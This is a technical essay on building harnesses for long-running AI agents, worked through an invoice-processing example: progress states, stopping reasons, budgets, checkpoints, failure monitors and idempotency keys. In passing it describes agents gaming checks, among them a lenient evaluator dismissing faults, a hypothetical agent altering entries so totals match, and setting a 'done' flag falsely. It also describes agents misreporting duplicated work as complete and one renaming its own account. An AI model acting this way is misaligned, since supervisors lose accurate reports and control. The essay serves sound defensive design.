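"Attempted" covers both an action that failed and one whose outcome is unknown, and the harness has to treat them differently. If the record lists the e-mail about invoice 150 as failed, the harness will send it again and the supplier may get two. If the record lists it as sent, the supplier may never hear about the disagreement. If the record lists the outcome as unknown, the harness will check the outbox first.

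A timeout is a common cause of unknown outcomes. It means only that no answer arrived in time, so the accounting system may have made the entry, rejected it or never received the request. Many programs nevertheless treat a timeout as a failure and retry.

The harness writes a log line before each external effect and can set the outcome there to "unknown", so the record is still correct if a crash follows. If the receiving system offers no way to look up what happened, the item has to stay unknown until a person decides.

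### Stopping for a good reason

Some invoices ought to stay unfinished. Qin and colleagues distinguish four decisions with which a run can end:

- **Completion:** the outputs that the request calls for are available.
- **Clarification:** important information is missing or ambiguous.
- **Safe non-execution:** the work should not go ahead because an input is invalid or contradictory.
- **Unsupported termination:** the requested tool or operation is not available.

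If an invoice has new bank details, the agent should ask for clarification. If a scan mixes pages from two invoices, the agent should enter neither, which is safe non-execution. If the accounting system does not accept an invoice's currency, the task ends in unsupported termination.

These stops should stay recorded as attempted or partially complete, depending on what has passed, with the reason for stopping in the last known outcome. If they were recorded as failures, the harness would try again, and an agent that keeps getting the same invoice back may start to guess. Recording them as complete would take them off the supervisor's list.

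The harness should require more than inaction before it accepts a stop, because a crashed agent also does nothing. In StructureClaw's tests, an agent gets credit for holding back only if it has asked the right question or explained the problem, and the log shows no analysis or attempt to run one. For new bank details, the record would need to include the question the agent sent, and the log would need to show that the agent did not change the details in the meantime. Without such a rule, an agent could avoid every difficult invoice by calling it unsupported.

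Agents are already fairly good at stopping when they should. Qin and colleagues gave nine models 50 scenarios with missing, contradictory or unsupported requests, three times each. The models asked for clarification in 95.8% of the cases that required it and refrained from analysis in 97.9% of the cases where they should have, but only 82.6% of the runs passed every check. Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly on both measures of restraint and still failed 15.3% of its runs for other reasons, so the rest of an item needs checking even when the agent stopped correctly.

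### How existing systems record progress

The task list in Anthropic's November 2025 experiment held more than 200 features. Each had a description, steps for testing it and a field called "passes", which started as false. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say that the agent tried each feature in a browser after building it and, if it worked, saved the code and set the field to true.

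Starting every feature at false is a good default, because an agent that does nothing leaves the whole list open. But the session that built a feature also decided whether it passed. The yes-or-no field also couldn't mark a feature as half-built, although half-built features had been one of the original problems. Sessions had run out of context in the middle of a feature, and the next session had to guess what had happened. Information about partial work went into a separate progress file as free text.

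In Anthropic's harness of March 2026, a second agent, the evaluator, decided whether work was complete. Before each stretch of work, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean and how to test it. They set 27 criteria for the video game program's level editor. The evaluator then operated the running program as a user would, and if the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, the whole stretch failed. At first the evaluator was lenient, finding real faults but then convincing itself that they did not matter. Its grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

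With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the build into separate stretches and ran the evaluator only after the build. In a test with a music production program, the evaluator still caught a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything. A single check at the end saves money if the build finishes without interruption, but if the build stops after two hours, the supervisor has only the builder's own report of the work done so far.

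StructAgent separates the roles most strictly. A planner chooses the next subgoal, an actor carries it out, and a verifier decides whether to mark each requirement as verified or invalidated, or leave its status unchanged. Every requirement starts as pending. In one task, the actor appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier couldn't find the file. It left the requirement pending until a later command showed the image on disk.

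On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, StructAgent raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2% and that of the stronger MiniMax-M3 from 75.2% to 78.9%. Agent S3, a rival harness without a verifier-controlled record, reached 60.2% with the same Qwen model and did better than StructAgent on tasks that span several applications, at 54.0% against 44.5%. With one run per task and about 350 tasks, the two-point overall difference between the harnesses could be chance. The results show that the rule is compatible with good performance, but they do not isolate its effect, because StructAgent also includes planning, memory and extra tools.

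Communication protocols also have task states, though they mainly track requests. *Tasks*, part of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, defines five states: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. A tool call that ran and returned an error counts as completed, because "failed" is only for errors in the exchange of messages. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, confirms that the version released in July 2026 works this way. Older Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers counts the same tool error as failed. A harness that copies the protocol's state into its work record could therefore start listing refused invoices as completed after an update.

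The protocol also allows an outcome to become unknown in several ways. When a client asks to cancel a task, the server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work, and the client may delete its own record at once, without learning how the task ended. Each task can have a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and later delete it. After a crash, the harness can look up a task if it has stored the task's identifier. If it crashed before storing the identifier, it has no standard way to find the task because, as Vaswani notes, the new version removed the method for listing tasks.

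Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, has more states for stopping. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists "input required" and "authentication required" for interrupted tasks, and "rejected" for tasks that an agent cannot or will not perform. Because "rejected" covers both cases, the supervisor can't tell from it whether to correct the input or find another tool. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists completed, failed, canceled and rejected as terminal states, so if the supervisor later finds an error in completed work, the harness has to record that itself.

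Invoice 150, with a confirmed entry and an e-mail that may or may not have gone out, would look like this in the four systems:

| System | How invoice 150 appears | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feature list | Not passing | An invoice that nobody has touched |
| StructAgent | Entry verified, e-mail pending | An e-mail that nobody has tried to send, unless someone reads the step log |
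| Model Context Protocol, one task per tool call | Entry completed, e-mail working or failed | An entry that the accounting system refused |
| Agent2Agent, one task per invoice | Working or failed | An invoice with no entry |

Protocol states still give useful information about the latest attempt. A harness can store them under "last known outcome" and use the checks to determine the item's state.

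### The record for 200 invoices

Suppose the agent has worked through all 200 invoices and stops. The checks have passed in full for 150, in part for 30 and not at all for 20. The supervisor sees this:

| State | Invoices | Last known outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 150 | All applicable checks passed | Supervisor decides whether to accept them |
| Partially complete | 22 | Clarification: one supplier has new bank details | Supervisor answers one question |
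| Partially complete | 8 | Failed: the mail server refused the e-mail | Harness sends it again |
| Attempted | 5 | Unknown: the connection dropped during entry | Harness looks for the entry |
| Attempted | 12 | Unsupported: the system does not accept the currency | Supervisor finds another route |
| Attempted | 3 | Safe non-execution: the scan mixes two invoices | Someone scans them again |

One answer about the bank details settles 22 of the 50 open invoices. The harness can handle another 13 by itself, and the remaining 15 need a person to do something outside the run. Even if the supervisor went through all 50 at 3 minutes each, that would take two and a half hours, compared with ten hours for all 200 invoices.

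If a run has only a single "done" flag, an agent that has gone through all 200 invoices but finished only 150 may well set it to true, which hides the 50 open cases. If the agent sets it to false, the supervisor cannot tell which invoices are finished.

A "done" flag for each invoice causes trouble when the run resumes. The agent finds 50 invoices that are not marked done and starts them again. Thirty of them already have a correct entry in the accounting system, so the agent creates 30 duplicates, or up to 35 if the five entries with unknown outcomes also went through. The 12 invoices in the wrong currency fail again. For the 3 mixed scans, the agent may guess this time which page belongs to which invoice.

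### The cost of checks and the risk of working to them

Recording detailed states takes effort, mainly because somebody has to write the acceptance checks. The effort per item is small when four checks apply to 200 similar invoices, but large when one part of one program needs 27 criteria. Anthropic's full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent on the video game program, and Prabaker and Wilson put the cost at about $200, though the harness also attempted a much larger program. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. A supervisor with ten invoices can check them by eye and needs no work record. Once the checks exist, recording the states takes almost no extra work, because the harness derives them from the results and the agent writes no extra reports.

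The more serious objection is that agents may work to satisfy the checks instead of doing the task. Written criteria can steer an agent strongly. When Anthropic included a phrase about "museum quality" in its criteria, the website designs moved towards one particular look. If the only check on an invoice were that the two totals agree, the agent could change a line of the entry until they did, hiding all 20 real disagreements without an e-mail about any of them. The entry check prevents this by comparing each line with the scan, which the agent cannot edit. A check is harder to satisfy dishonestly if it uses a source that the agent has no permission to change.

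An agent can game a "done" flag more easily than any of these checks, because it only has to set the flag. But a detailed record can make a supervisor too confident. The evaluator of Anthropic's music program could operate every control but could not hear the result, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the program was well developed but the music was poor. The record should therefore list the checks next to the word "complete", so that the supervisor can see what they leave out, such as how the music sounds, before accepting the work.

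## Setting limits on what the agent may try

When an item fails its acceptance checks, the agent can try another approach, and without a limit it may keep trying until the money runs out. Bounded exploration means letting the agent try different approaches within limits on cost, time, number of attempts and the resources it can reach. The harness has to enforce these limits, because an instruction such as "spend no more than $50" is only text in the context window. The model may not follow it, and it may be lost when the context is summarized.

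### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for the 200 invoices | Who enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, tokens, money and time | 12 steps and 6 minutes per invoice; $50 for the run | Harness | The run pauses at a checkpoint |
| Attempts per item | Three per invoice | Harness, using the work record | The agent moves on to the next invoice |
| Files, accounts and networks | Scans are read-only; the agent's account can create entries but not change bank details | Operating system, accounting system and network | The action fails, and the agent may ask for access |
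| External effects | Ten e-mails before the supervisor has read them | Harness holds the next one; supervisor releases it | The eleventh e-mail waits |

Steps, tokens, money and time need separate counters because each misses something. Every model call resends the history, so calls grow as the run continues. In the invoice example, a call processes about 44,000 tokens at the start of the run and almost 200,000 just before the harness condenses the conversation. A step limit counts each call as one step, even though the later call costs more than four times as much at the same price per token. A money limit accounts for that difference but misses a hanging command, which uses no tokens. Only a time limit catches a hanging command, and the timer has to run outside the process that is waiting.

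The harness should check the budget before each call and refuse the call if its maximum cost exceeds the money left. It also needs limits for each item. If a run of 200 invoices has only an overall limit of $50, one unreadable scan can use up the money for the other 199.

Budgets do little to prevent a single harmful action. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" did so in one action, so no reasonable step limit would have prevented it, but denying the account permission to change user names would have.

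Jain and Vedam (2026) combined budgets with access limits in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, a study of when to restart coding agents. Each attempt had a fixed number of model calls and ran in a sandbox without a network connection. The tests that decided whether an attempt succeeded were outside the sandbox, and an audit of the successful attempts found none that had tampered with the tests.

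### What the agent hands over

A limit is useful to the supervisor only if the run stops in a state that somebody can understand and continue. At each limit, the supervisor should receive:

- the limit reached and the amount used;
- the recorded state of every open item;
- the approaches tried on the current item, with the check that each one failed;
- the external effects that have gone out, are waiting or have an unknown outcome;
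- the checkpoint to resume from;
- the agent's proposal for what to try next, with an estimate of the cost.

The harness can use its own records to fill in everything except the proposal. The agent needs a model call to write the proposal, so the harness should reserve enough budget for that call. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for training agents to operate desktop software and websites. Each checkpoint in that system includes the remaining budget, action history, notes and tool settings.

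An attempt that reaches a limit has not necessarily failed. Jain and Vedam record whether an attempt passed the tests, broke down visibly, or was still running when its calls ran out. In the last case, nobody knows whether the attempt would have succeeded. The work record should therefore give its last known outcome as "limit reached" and leave the item marked as attempted or partially complete.

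### Acting before looking

Agents can also explore too little. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi et al., 2026) calls this premature exploitation, in which the agent acts on what it learned in training before it has found out how its present environment works. For example, an agent might assume that the accounting system rejects duplicate invoice numbers because most do, and enter 30 duplicates before finding that this one accepts them.

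To measure exploration separately from success at a task, Ye and colleagues list the facts that a careful explorer could discover in an environment, such as its rooms, its objects and the actions that work on them. They take these facts from the environment's own software. They call each fact a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with saved state. If there are M facts, the agent's coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i$$

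where f_i is 1 if the agent found fact i and 0 if it did not. A program decides this by matching text in the agent's record, so no model has to judge.

The experiment used three text-based worlds, which were a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Each model had up to 100 steps to explore without a task and then wrote a summary of what it had learned. A small model, Qwen3-4B, received the summary and attempted tasks in the same world. Because Qwen3-4B always attempted the tasks, any change in its success came from the quality of the exploration.

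| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Poor exploration was worse than none, apparently because an incomplete summary misleads the agent. Even a better explorer did harm when it had only 10 steps. Training on tasks alone also reduced coverage. In one household, a model trained this way looked once at the room, declared its exploration done and wrote a summary of what households usually contain. In a kitchen, it later spent its last five steps trying to cool a mug with a fridge it was not standing next to. A model also rewarded for coverage during training cooled its mug and finished in seven steps.

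When Ye and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2% without exploration beforehand, and to 79.5% with it. In one set of diagnostics, the share of repeated actions in failed attempts fell from 63.4% to 24.9%.

These results are weak evidence that current agents explore poorly. The low scores come from small open models, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, found almost everything. Models are also instructed to explore, so the test measures whether they can, not whether they would before an ordinary task. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether they would. Agents chose 50 times between two other agents of different quality. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

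A harness can set a minimum amount of exploration as well as a maximum. Before the first invoice, it could give the agent 20 minutes in a test copy of the accounting system to learn how it handles duplicates, foreign currencies and mixed tax rates. That adds 5% to a job of 6 hours 40 minutes, and the agent explores only once for all 200 invoices. It should use a copy because Ye and colleagues instruct the agent to execute actions instead of assuming what they do, which in the live system would mean making real payments.

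### Searching from saved states

Checkpoints let the agent try different approaches from the same point without repeating the earlier work. The harness restores a checkpoint several times, lets the agent continue differently each time, and keeps the branch with the best result.

Suppose a task has three stages, each attempt at a stage succeeds half the time, and a reliable check follows every stage. By the formula for crashes and restarts, an agent that returns to the beginning after each failure will make 14 attempts on average to finish the task, while an agent that returns to the last checkpoint will make 6. On average, three of those 6 attempts fail, so a budget that covers only the successful path would usually stop the search too early.

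*EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) lets a programmer add this kind of search to an existing agent. The programmer marks the places where a result may vary, usually just before a model call, and adds instructions that score the work so far. At each marked place, the software saves the program's position and variables. A search procedure then picks a saved state, copies it, runs the program to the next marked place and records the score.

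Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best states, continues each in several ways, and again keeps only the best. A simpler alternative, best-of-N, runs the whole task N times and picks the best final result. If the agent translates one function badly, beam search can drop that attempt early, whereas best-of-N runs it to the end.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on an agent that translates programs from Java to Python. They scored each translation by the share of test inputs on which it gave the same output as the original. On the smallest of five programs, beam search over both files and individual functions did best, although its lead over the runner-up could be chance. On the other four, it did better overall than the simpler methods at about the same cost ($13.50 to $39 per run). Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports that beam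 search raised the agent's accuracy from 15% to 40% on several programs. The agent generates its own test inputs, so these figures may overstate how much of the translation is right.

The score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the cost. If going from $5 to $10 adds six points, the next six points cost another $10 and the six after that another $20. Capping the money spent on a search therefore loses less quality the higher the cap is.

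EnCompass works only for agents whose sequence of steps is written in code. The NorthCUA system applies a similar idea to agents that choose their own steps. Its purpose is to collect successful examples of difficult tasks for training, but the procedure would also suit supervised work:

1. A planning agent reads the request and the code that will check the result, and divides the task into milestones, each with its own check.
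2. The working agent tries to reach the first milestone, several times if necessary.
3. When an attempt passes, the harness saves the sandbox together with the agent's notes and history.
4. Attempts at the next milestone start from that checkpoint. If one fails, the checkpoint is still there for another.
5. After the last milestone, the original check tests the whole result, including the early parts.

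In one case, the agent had to build a 3D model of a greenhouse café. One branch failed because a ring in the roof missed its supporting posts. Two others produced a sound frame, and the search continued from there. Later, one branch misplaced the solar cells and another left the glass opaque, which hid the interior. The agent resumed from a checkpoint that already had the frame and furniture to fix the glass. The final check in step 5 matters because a milestone check can pass a flawed state, and every later branch then inherits the flaw.

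The *NorthCUA Technical Report* counts failed attempts, inspections, and the saving and branching of snapshots towards the search budget. Snapshots can use a large part of that budget. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives preliminary figures of 66 milliseconds for a checkpoint of the file system alone and 11.21 seconds for 2 GB with containers. At those speeds, sixteen checkpoints would take about one second or three minutes, and three minutes is longer than the agent needs for an invoice. The faster method doesn't save running programs, so it is suitable only if the branches don't need them.

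Branches also need a shared budget. If a checkpoint records $10 remaining and five branches each start with that amount, they can spend $50 between them. The harness should charge all branches to one account that restoring a checkpoint cannot reset.

Branches also can't share the external systems they change. *Agentic Data Environments* points out that copying a program with an open database connection does not isolate the copies, because both would write to the same database. *DeltaBox* describes the usual setup for best-of-N, where each attempt gets its own clone of the starting environment. For the invoices, each branch would work on a test copy, and only the chosen branch's entries and e-mails would go to the real systems.

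### When another attempt is no longer worth it

A common formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one success in k tries:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The formula assumes that every item has the same chance p of being solved on each attempt, and that attempts are independent, so a failure reveals nothing about the next try. Under those assumptions, persistence looks like a good policy, because with p at 25% the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 94%.

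Suppose instead that 80 of the 200 scans are poor. Of these, 40 are blurred, and each attempt to read one has a 50% chance of success. The other 40 lack a page, so no attempt can succeed. The first attempt completes 20 of the 80, or 25%, as in the simple formula. Of the 60 left, only 20 are solvable, and the second attempt completes 10 of them. The third completes 5 of the remaining 50. That leaves 45 scans, of which 5 are solvable, so the fourth attempt has a 2.5 in 45 chance of success, or about 5.6%.

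For any share s of solvable items, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after k failures is

$$\frac{s\,p\,(1-p)^k}{s\,(1-p)^k + 1 - s}$$

where p is now the chance of success on a solvable item.

| Attempt | Chance of success if all items are alike | Chance if half are unsolvable | Total solved if all are alike | Total solved if half are unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
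| 2 | 25% | 16.7% | 43.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 57.8% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 5.6% | 68.4% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.9% | 76.3% | 48.4% |

Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success times the value of a success exceeds its cost. If an attempt costs $0.15 and a completed invoice saves the supervisor three minutes, worth $2, the chance has to be above 7.5%. The third attempt is worth making, but the fourth is not, because a fourth attempt at all 45 invoices would cost $6.75 and save $5. Under the simple formula, the chance stays at 25%, so the agent would never stop trying.

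Imperfect checks are another reason to stop early. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 2% of bad results. About 6% of the invoices accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to about 25% of those accepted on the fourth, because by then most of the remaining invoices can pass only by mistake.

Real tasks also vary in difficulty. Jain and Vedam ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, five times on each of 19 software problems, and 65 of the 95 attempts succeeded. If the problems were all equally hard, five attempts at each would solve 99.7% of them, or practically all 19. The model solved 14 and failed every attempt at the other 5. Jain and Vedam gave four of those 5 a further 60 attempts under other conditions, and only two attempts succeeded. They had chosen some problems because they were hard, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. An engineer can estimate them by running a pilot with several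 attempts per task and counting the tasks that fail every time.

### What a failure monitor is worth

The calculation so far uses only the number of failures. A monitor could also watch an attempt in progress and restart it early if it predicts failure. Jain and Vedam show that even an accurate monitor can do harm.

Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if it continued, and p the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor raises the alarm on a share τ of the attempts that would fail, and wrongly on a share φ of those that would succeed. If every alarm leads to a restart from the beginning, the success rate changes by

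$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\varphi\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart turns into failures. The formula assumes that the new attempt is independent of the old one and that monitoring adds no overhead.

The benefit of a monitor that is right 90% of the time depends on how likely a fresh attempt is to succeed. With τ at 0.9, φ at 0.1 and q at 0.5, the monitor raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if a fresh attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding. It makes no difference if the chance is 10%, and lowers the rate by 5 points if a fresh attempt cannot succeed. For scans with a missing page, even a perfect monitor would not increase the number of invoices completed, but it would save money if the harness stopped the attempt instead of restarting it.

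Jain and Vedam then tested whether a simple restart rule would help. They used 19 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, all involving SymPy, a mathematics library. An agent could either use all 30 model calls in one attempt or stop after 16 and start afresh with the other 14. They ran the full attempts, tested the code after every action, and used the results to calculate what each rule would have achieved. Before each new stage, they fixed the tasks, the rule and the measure of success.

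| Model and problems | Restart after 16 calls | One attempt of 30 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 problems | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 problems | 26.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 new problems | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 harder problems | 0% | 4% |

The small gain in the top row comes from one failed attempt at a problem that Luna usually solved quickly. Jain and Vedam also chose the 16-call cutoff from those same results, and the gain disappeared on new problems. Across all 19 problems, Luna scored 68.2% with restarts and 68.4% without. The rule badly hurt DeepSeek's results, because DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls.

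In a later, unplanned analysis, they checked when and on which problems the records justified a restart. None of the 103 comparisons gave a clear answer, because five attempts per problem are too few. By their cautious method, it takes 42 attempts without a success to conclude that the chance of success is at most 10%. Few teams will have that many attempts at one problem, so a restart rule usually has to rely on evidence from similar problems.

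SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of capability. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark is still useful for comparing stopping rules, since both rules are applied to the same problems and tests. But a model that has memorized a solution may finish sooner than it would on new work, so the figures of 16 and 30 calls are not safe to copy.

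A better monitor can help when paired with a better response to its alarms. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from the course of an attempt. On the same benchmark, restarting from nothing after an alarm raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Their own recovery method, which can draw on the failed attempt's edits, raised it to 71.8%. The monitor's value depended on what the harness did after the alarm, which fits Jain and Vedam's argument.

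A reset that keeps the agent's earlier work can also fail. Jain and Vedam tested one that cleared the conversation but kept the files after an agent sent three invalid replies in a row. None of 20 attempts with the reset succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%.

### Slow work and tight limits

Limits can cut off work that is slow but sound. A cutoff that looked good for another model would have lost most of DeepSeek's successes. Even for a single model, a cutoff chosen on some problems can fail on another. Jain and Vedam chose the best cutoff for Luna from six of the first seven problems and got 10 calls. Luna had solved the remaining problem in every full attempt, after 8 to 16 calls, but the 10-call cutoff would have reduced its success on that problem to 49%.

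These comparisons assume that an attempt is discarded when it reaches the limit. If the run is resumable, the agent can pause there instead. For example, if an invoice with 60 lines needs 9 minutes and the limit is 6, resuming it with a larger budget takes only 3 more minutes. But the supervisor has to decide what to do with each paused run. If 30 invoices reach the limit and each decision takes a minute, that is half an hour of interruptions, so a very tight limit can take more time than it saves.

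Raising an agent's call limit does not always help. When Jain and Vedam doubled the limit to 60 calls on four problems that Luna had never solved, only one of 20 attempts succeeded, and it did so at call 17, within the original limit. Seventeen of the 20 ended because the agent kept sending invalid replies. Restarting after such a visible breakdown would have raised the success rate from 5% to 9% with the same total budget, but cutting off attempts that were still running added no benefit.

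After a visible breakdown, the harness can use the remaining budget for a new attempt. If an invoice reaches its time limit but another part of it has passed a check since the last extension, the harness can automatically add a few minutes, up to a fixed total. If no other part has passed, it should refer the decision to the supervisor and show how many extensions the invoice has already had. If a scan is missing a page, the agent should ask for the page, because more time won't supply it.

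## Pausing, resuming and not acting twice

In the invoice job, the harness releases ten e-mails and holds the eleventh until the supervisor has read them. Suppose the eleventh concerns invoice 110, whose lines add up to $1,240 in the accounting system, while the total on the document is $1,420. The agent writes the e-mail on Tuesday, the supervisor approves it on Thursday, and the harness sends it. Even if the machine crashes at any point in between, the supplier should receive exactly one e-mail, in the words the supervisor approved.

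### One e-mail through a two-day pause

Pausing is the easy part. Holloran's *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026) shows that an engineer using OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can mark a tool as needing approval with one line of code. When the model calls the tool, the run stops and returns the pending call with a state that the harness can store and load days later. If the tool sends an e-mail, the effect of a crash depends on how far the harness has got.

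| Step | Record on disk | Effect of a crash just after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent proposes the e-mail. | Nothing | The resumed agent writes it again, perhaps in other words. Nobody has seen the first version, so this does no harm. |
| 2. The harness stores the exact recipient, subject and text, with an identifier. | "Awaiting approval" | The request survives. The harness shows the stored text and does not ask the model for a new one. |
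| 3. The harness shuts down the run and waits. | "Awaiting approval" | None, because nothing is running. |
| 4. The supervisor approves, and the harness stores the approval. | "Approved", with name and time | The run resumes with the approval. |
| 5. The harness records that it is about to send. | "Sending" | The e-mail has not gone out, but the record cannot show that. |
| 6. The mail server accepts the e-mail. | "Sending" | The e-mail has gone out, but the record cannot show that. |
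| 7. The harness records the server's answer. | "Sent" | None. |

If the crash happens after the supervisor approves the request but before step 4 finishes, the approval is lost. The supervisor finds the request still open and approves it again, which does no harm as long as approving twice can never send the e-mail twice.

Steps 5 and 6 are the hard cases because a crash after either one leaves the same status on disk, so the resumed run can't tell from the record whether the e-mail was sent. Saving more often would not help, because the harness and the mail server keep separate records and no single operation changes both. Step 5 is still useful because without it, a crash after step 6 would leave the record at "approved", and the resumed run would send the e-mail again with no warning that it might be a duplicate.

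### At most once or at least once

A harness that finds the word "sending" after a crash can follow one of two rules. Under at-most-once execution, it never repeats an action it may already have started, so the supplier gets one e-mail or none. Under at-least-once execution, it repeats the action until it has recorded a result, so the supplier gets one or more e-mails.

Suppose a crash or a lost connection interrupts 1% of the job's 220 entries and e-mails between steps 5 and 7, or about two per run, and half of these interruptions come before the receiving system has acted. The first rule then leaves about one effect missing per run, and the second produces about one duplicate. An engineer can choose the rule for each tool. Looking up a supplier's address twice does no harm, so the harness can retry. If it loses contact during a payment, it should stop and check whether the payment went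 through.

Commercial systems usually promise only that an action will run at least once. In *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents*, a post about a Microsoft product that keeps agents running through crashes, tamirdresher (2026) writes, "Activities run at least once, not exactly once". The post advises engineers to remove duplicates at the point where the outside change happens. Temporal, which rebuilds a run from its log, also runs activities at least once, and *Resume Means Resume* notes that it relies on the caller to supply an identifier for external effects. A harness therefore gets exactly one effect by sending a request at least once to a system that ignores repeats.

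### Holding e-mails in an outbox

The harness can also separate the agent's decision to send an e-mail from the sending itself by using an outbox, a table in the harness's own database where outgoing e-mails wait for another program to send them. The harness saves the e-mail and the updated work record in one database transaction, which stores both or neither, so after a crash the record can never list an e-mail that is missing from the outbox. The sending program still has to carry out steps 5 to 7, so the outbox does not remove the need to detect duplicates.

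An outbox also lets someone delete an e-mail before it is sent. The mistake about tax went unnoticed for about four and a half hours, so holding every e-mail for five hours would have let the supervisor delete all 135 wrong ones. But justified e-mails would also arrive five hours late, and some would be out of date by then.

### Keys that survive a rewrite

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting an invoice's due date to 30 June is idempotent, but adding an entry to the accounts is not. An idempotency key makes operations like adding an entry safe to repeat. The key is an identifier that the harness sends with the request, and the receiving system stores it with the result. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result instead of repeating the operation.

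Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* tells engineers to make every step idempotent before they add checkpoints. It recommends idempotency keys for external calls and conditional writes for changes to stored data. For example, a conditional write might update a supplier's record only if it is still at version 7. The first write changes the version to 8, so a repeated write fails without changing the record.

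If the accounting system deletes keys after 24 hours and the machine is down for a weekend, it will treat Monday's retry as a new request. Ordinary e-mail has no such key. The harness can put its identifier in a hidden header and search the sent mail for it before retrying, but the search may not yet include the latest messages, so an empty result a second after the crash is weak evidence that the e-mail wasn't sent.

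A key computed from the text of the e-mail also fails when the model rewrites it. If the first attempt reads "The total on invoice 110 is $180 too high" and the retry reads "Invoice 110 asks for $180 more than its lines add up to", the supplier gets both. The key should instead name the piece of work:

$$\text{key} = (\text{job},\ \text{work item},\ \text{kind of effect},\ \text{number})$$

Here that gives "March invoices, 110, disagreement e-mail, 1", regardless of the e-mail's wording. The first part has to name the job rather than the run, because a supervisor who abandons a run and starts a new one still wants only one e-mail per disagreement. The last number allows for a deliberate reminder, which would be number 2. The harness assigns a new number only when the plan calls for another e-mail, not when an attempt fails.

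Holloran recommends using the identifier of the tool call as the key. This works if the harness stored the call and resumes from it, because a double click or a retry after a timeout then has the same identifier. If the harness resumes from a point before the call, the model makes a new call with a new identifier, and the key no longer prevents the action from running twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured how much keys help when agents use tools over a network that loses messages. Under the tools' original rules, some operations accepted no key, and the duplicate rate was 28%. When every write accepted one, agents attached a key in 98% of episodes and the rate fell to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or had changed the key when it retried. A guard program that attached the keys itself raised exactly-once success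 to 99%. Without keys on every write, even an idealised policy that could see requests still in transit reached only 87% success, because the network can deliver one request twice. The agents' own reports were unreliable, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

Agents that write code can repeat several effects at once. Such an agent may run one block of code that enters three invoices and e-mails two suppliers. If the block fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and runs the new version. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs of ten models in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They confirmed 145 such partial failures and could determine the outcome of 143. In 30 of those, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the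 rate at 24.6%.

Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product, and an idempotency key cannot prevent either. A search for repeated calls found three quarters of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. So before the agent rewrites a failed block, the harness should give it the log of successful changes.

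### Compensating actions

When an unwanted effect has already happened, the remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. The software engineering site tianpan.co (2026) recommends defining one for every external action before an agent may use it. This forces engineers to work out what they can take back. They can easily close a task that the agent opened by mistake in a project tracker, but they can only partly withdraw a discount and cannot unsend a message to a customer.

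The agent can correct a wrong entry in the accounts by adding a reversing entry, which leaves both lines visible. If it sends a wrong e-mail, it can only follow up with a correction, and by then the supplier may have issued a new invoice. The order of steps therefore matters: if the agent enters an invoice before it writes to the supplier, it can fix an error found between the two steps with one reversing entry.

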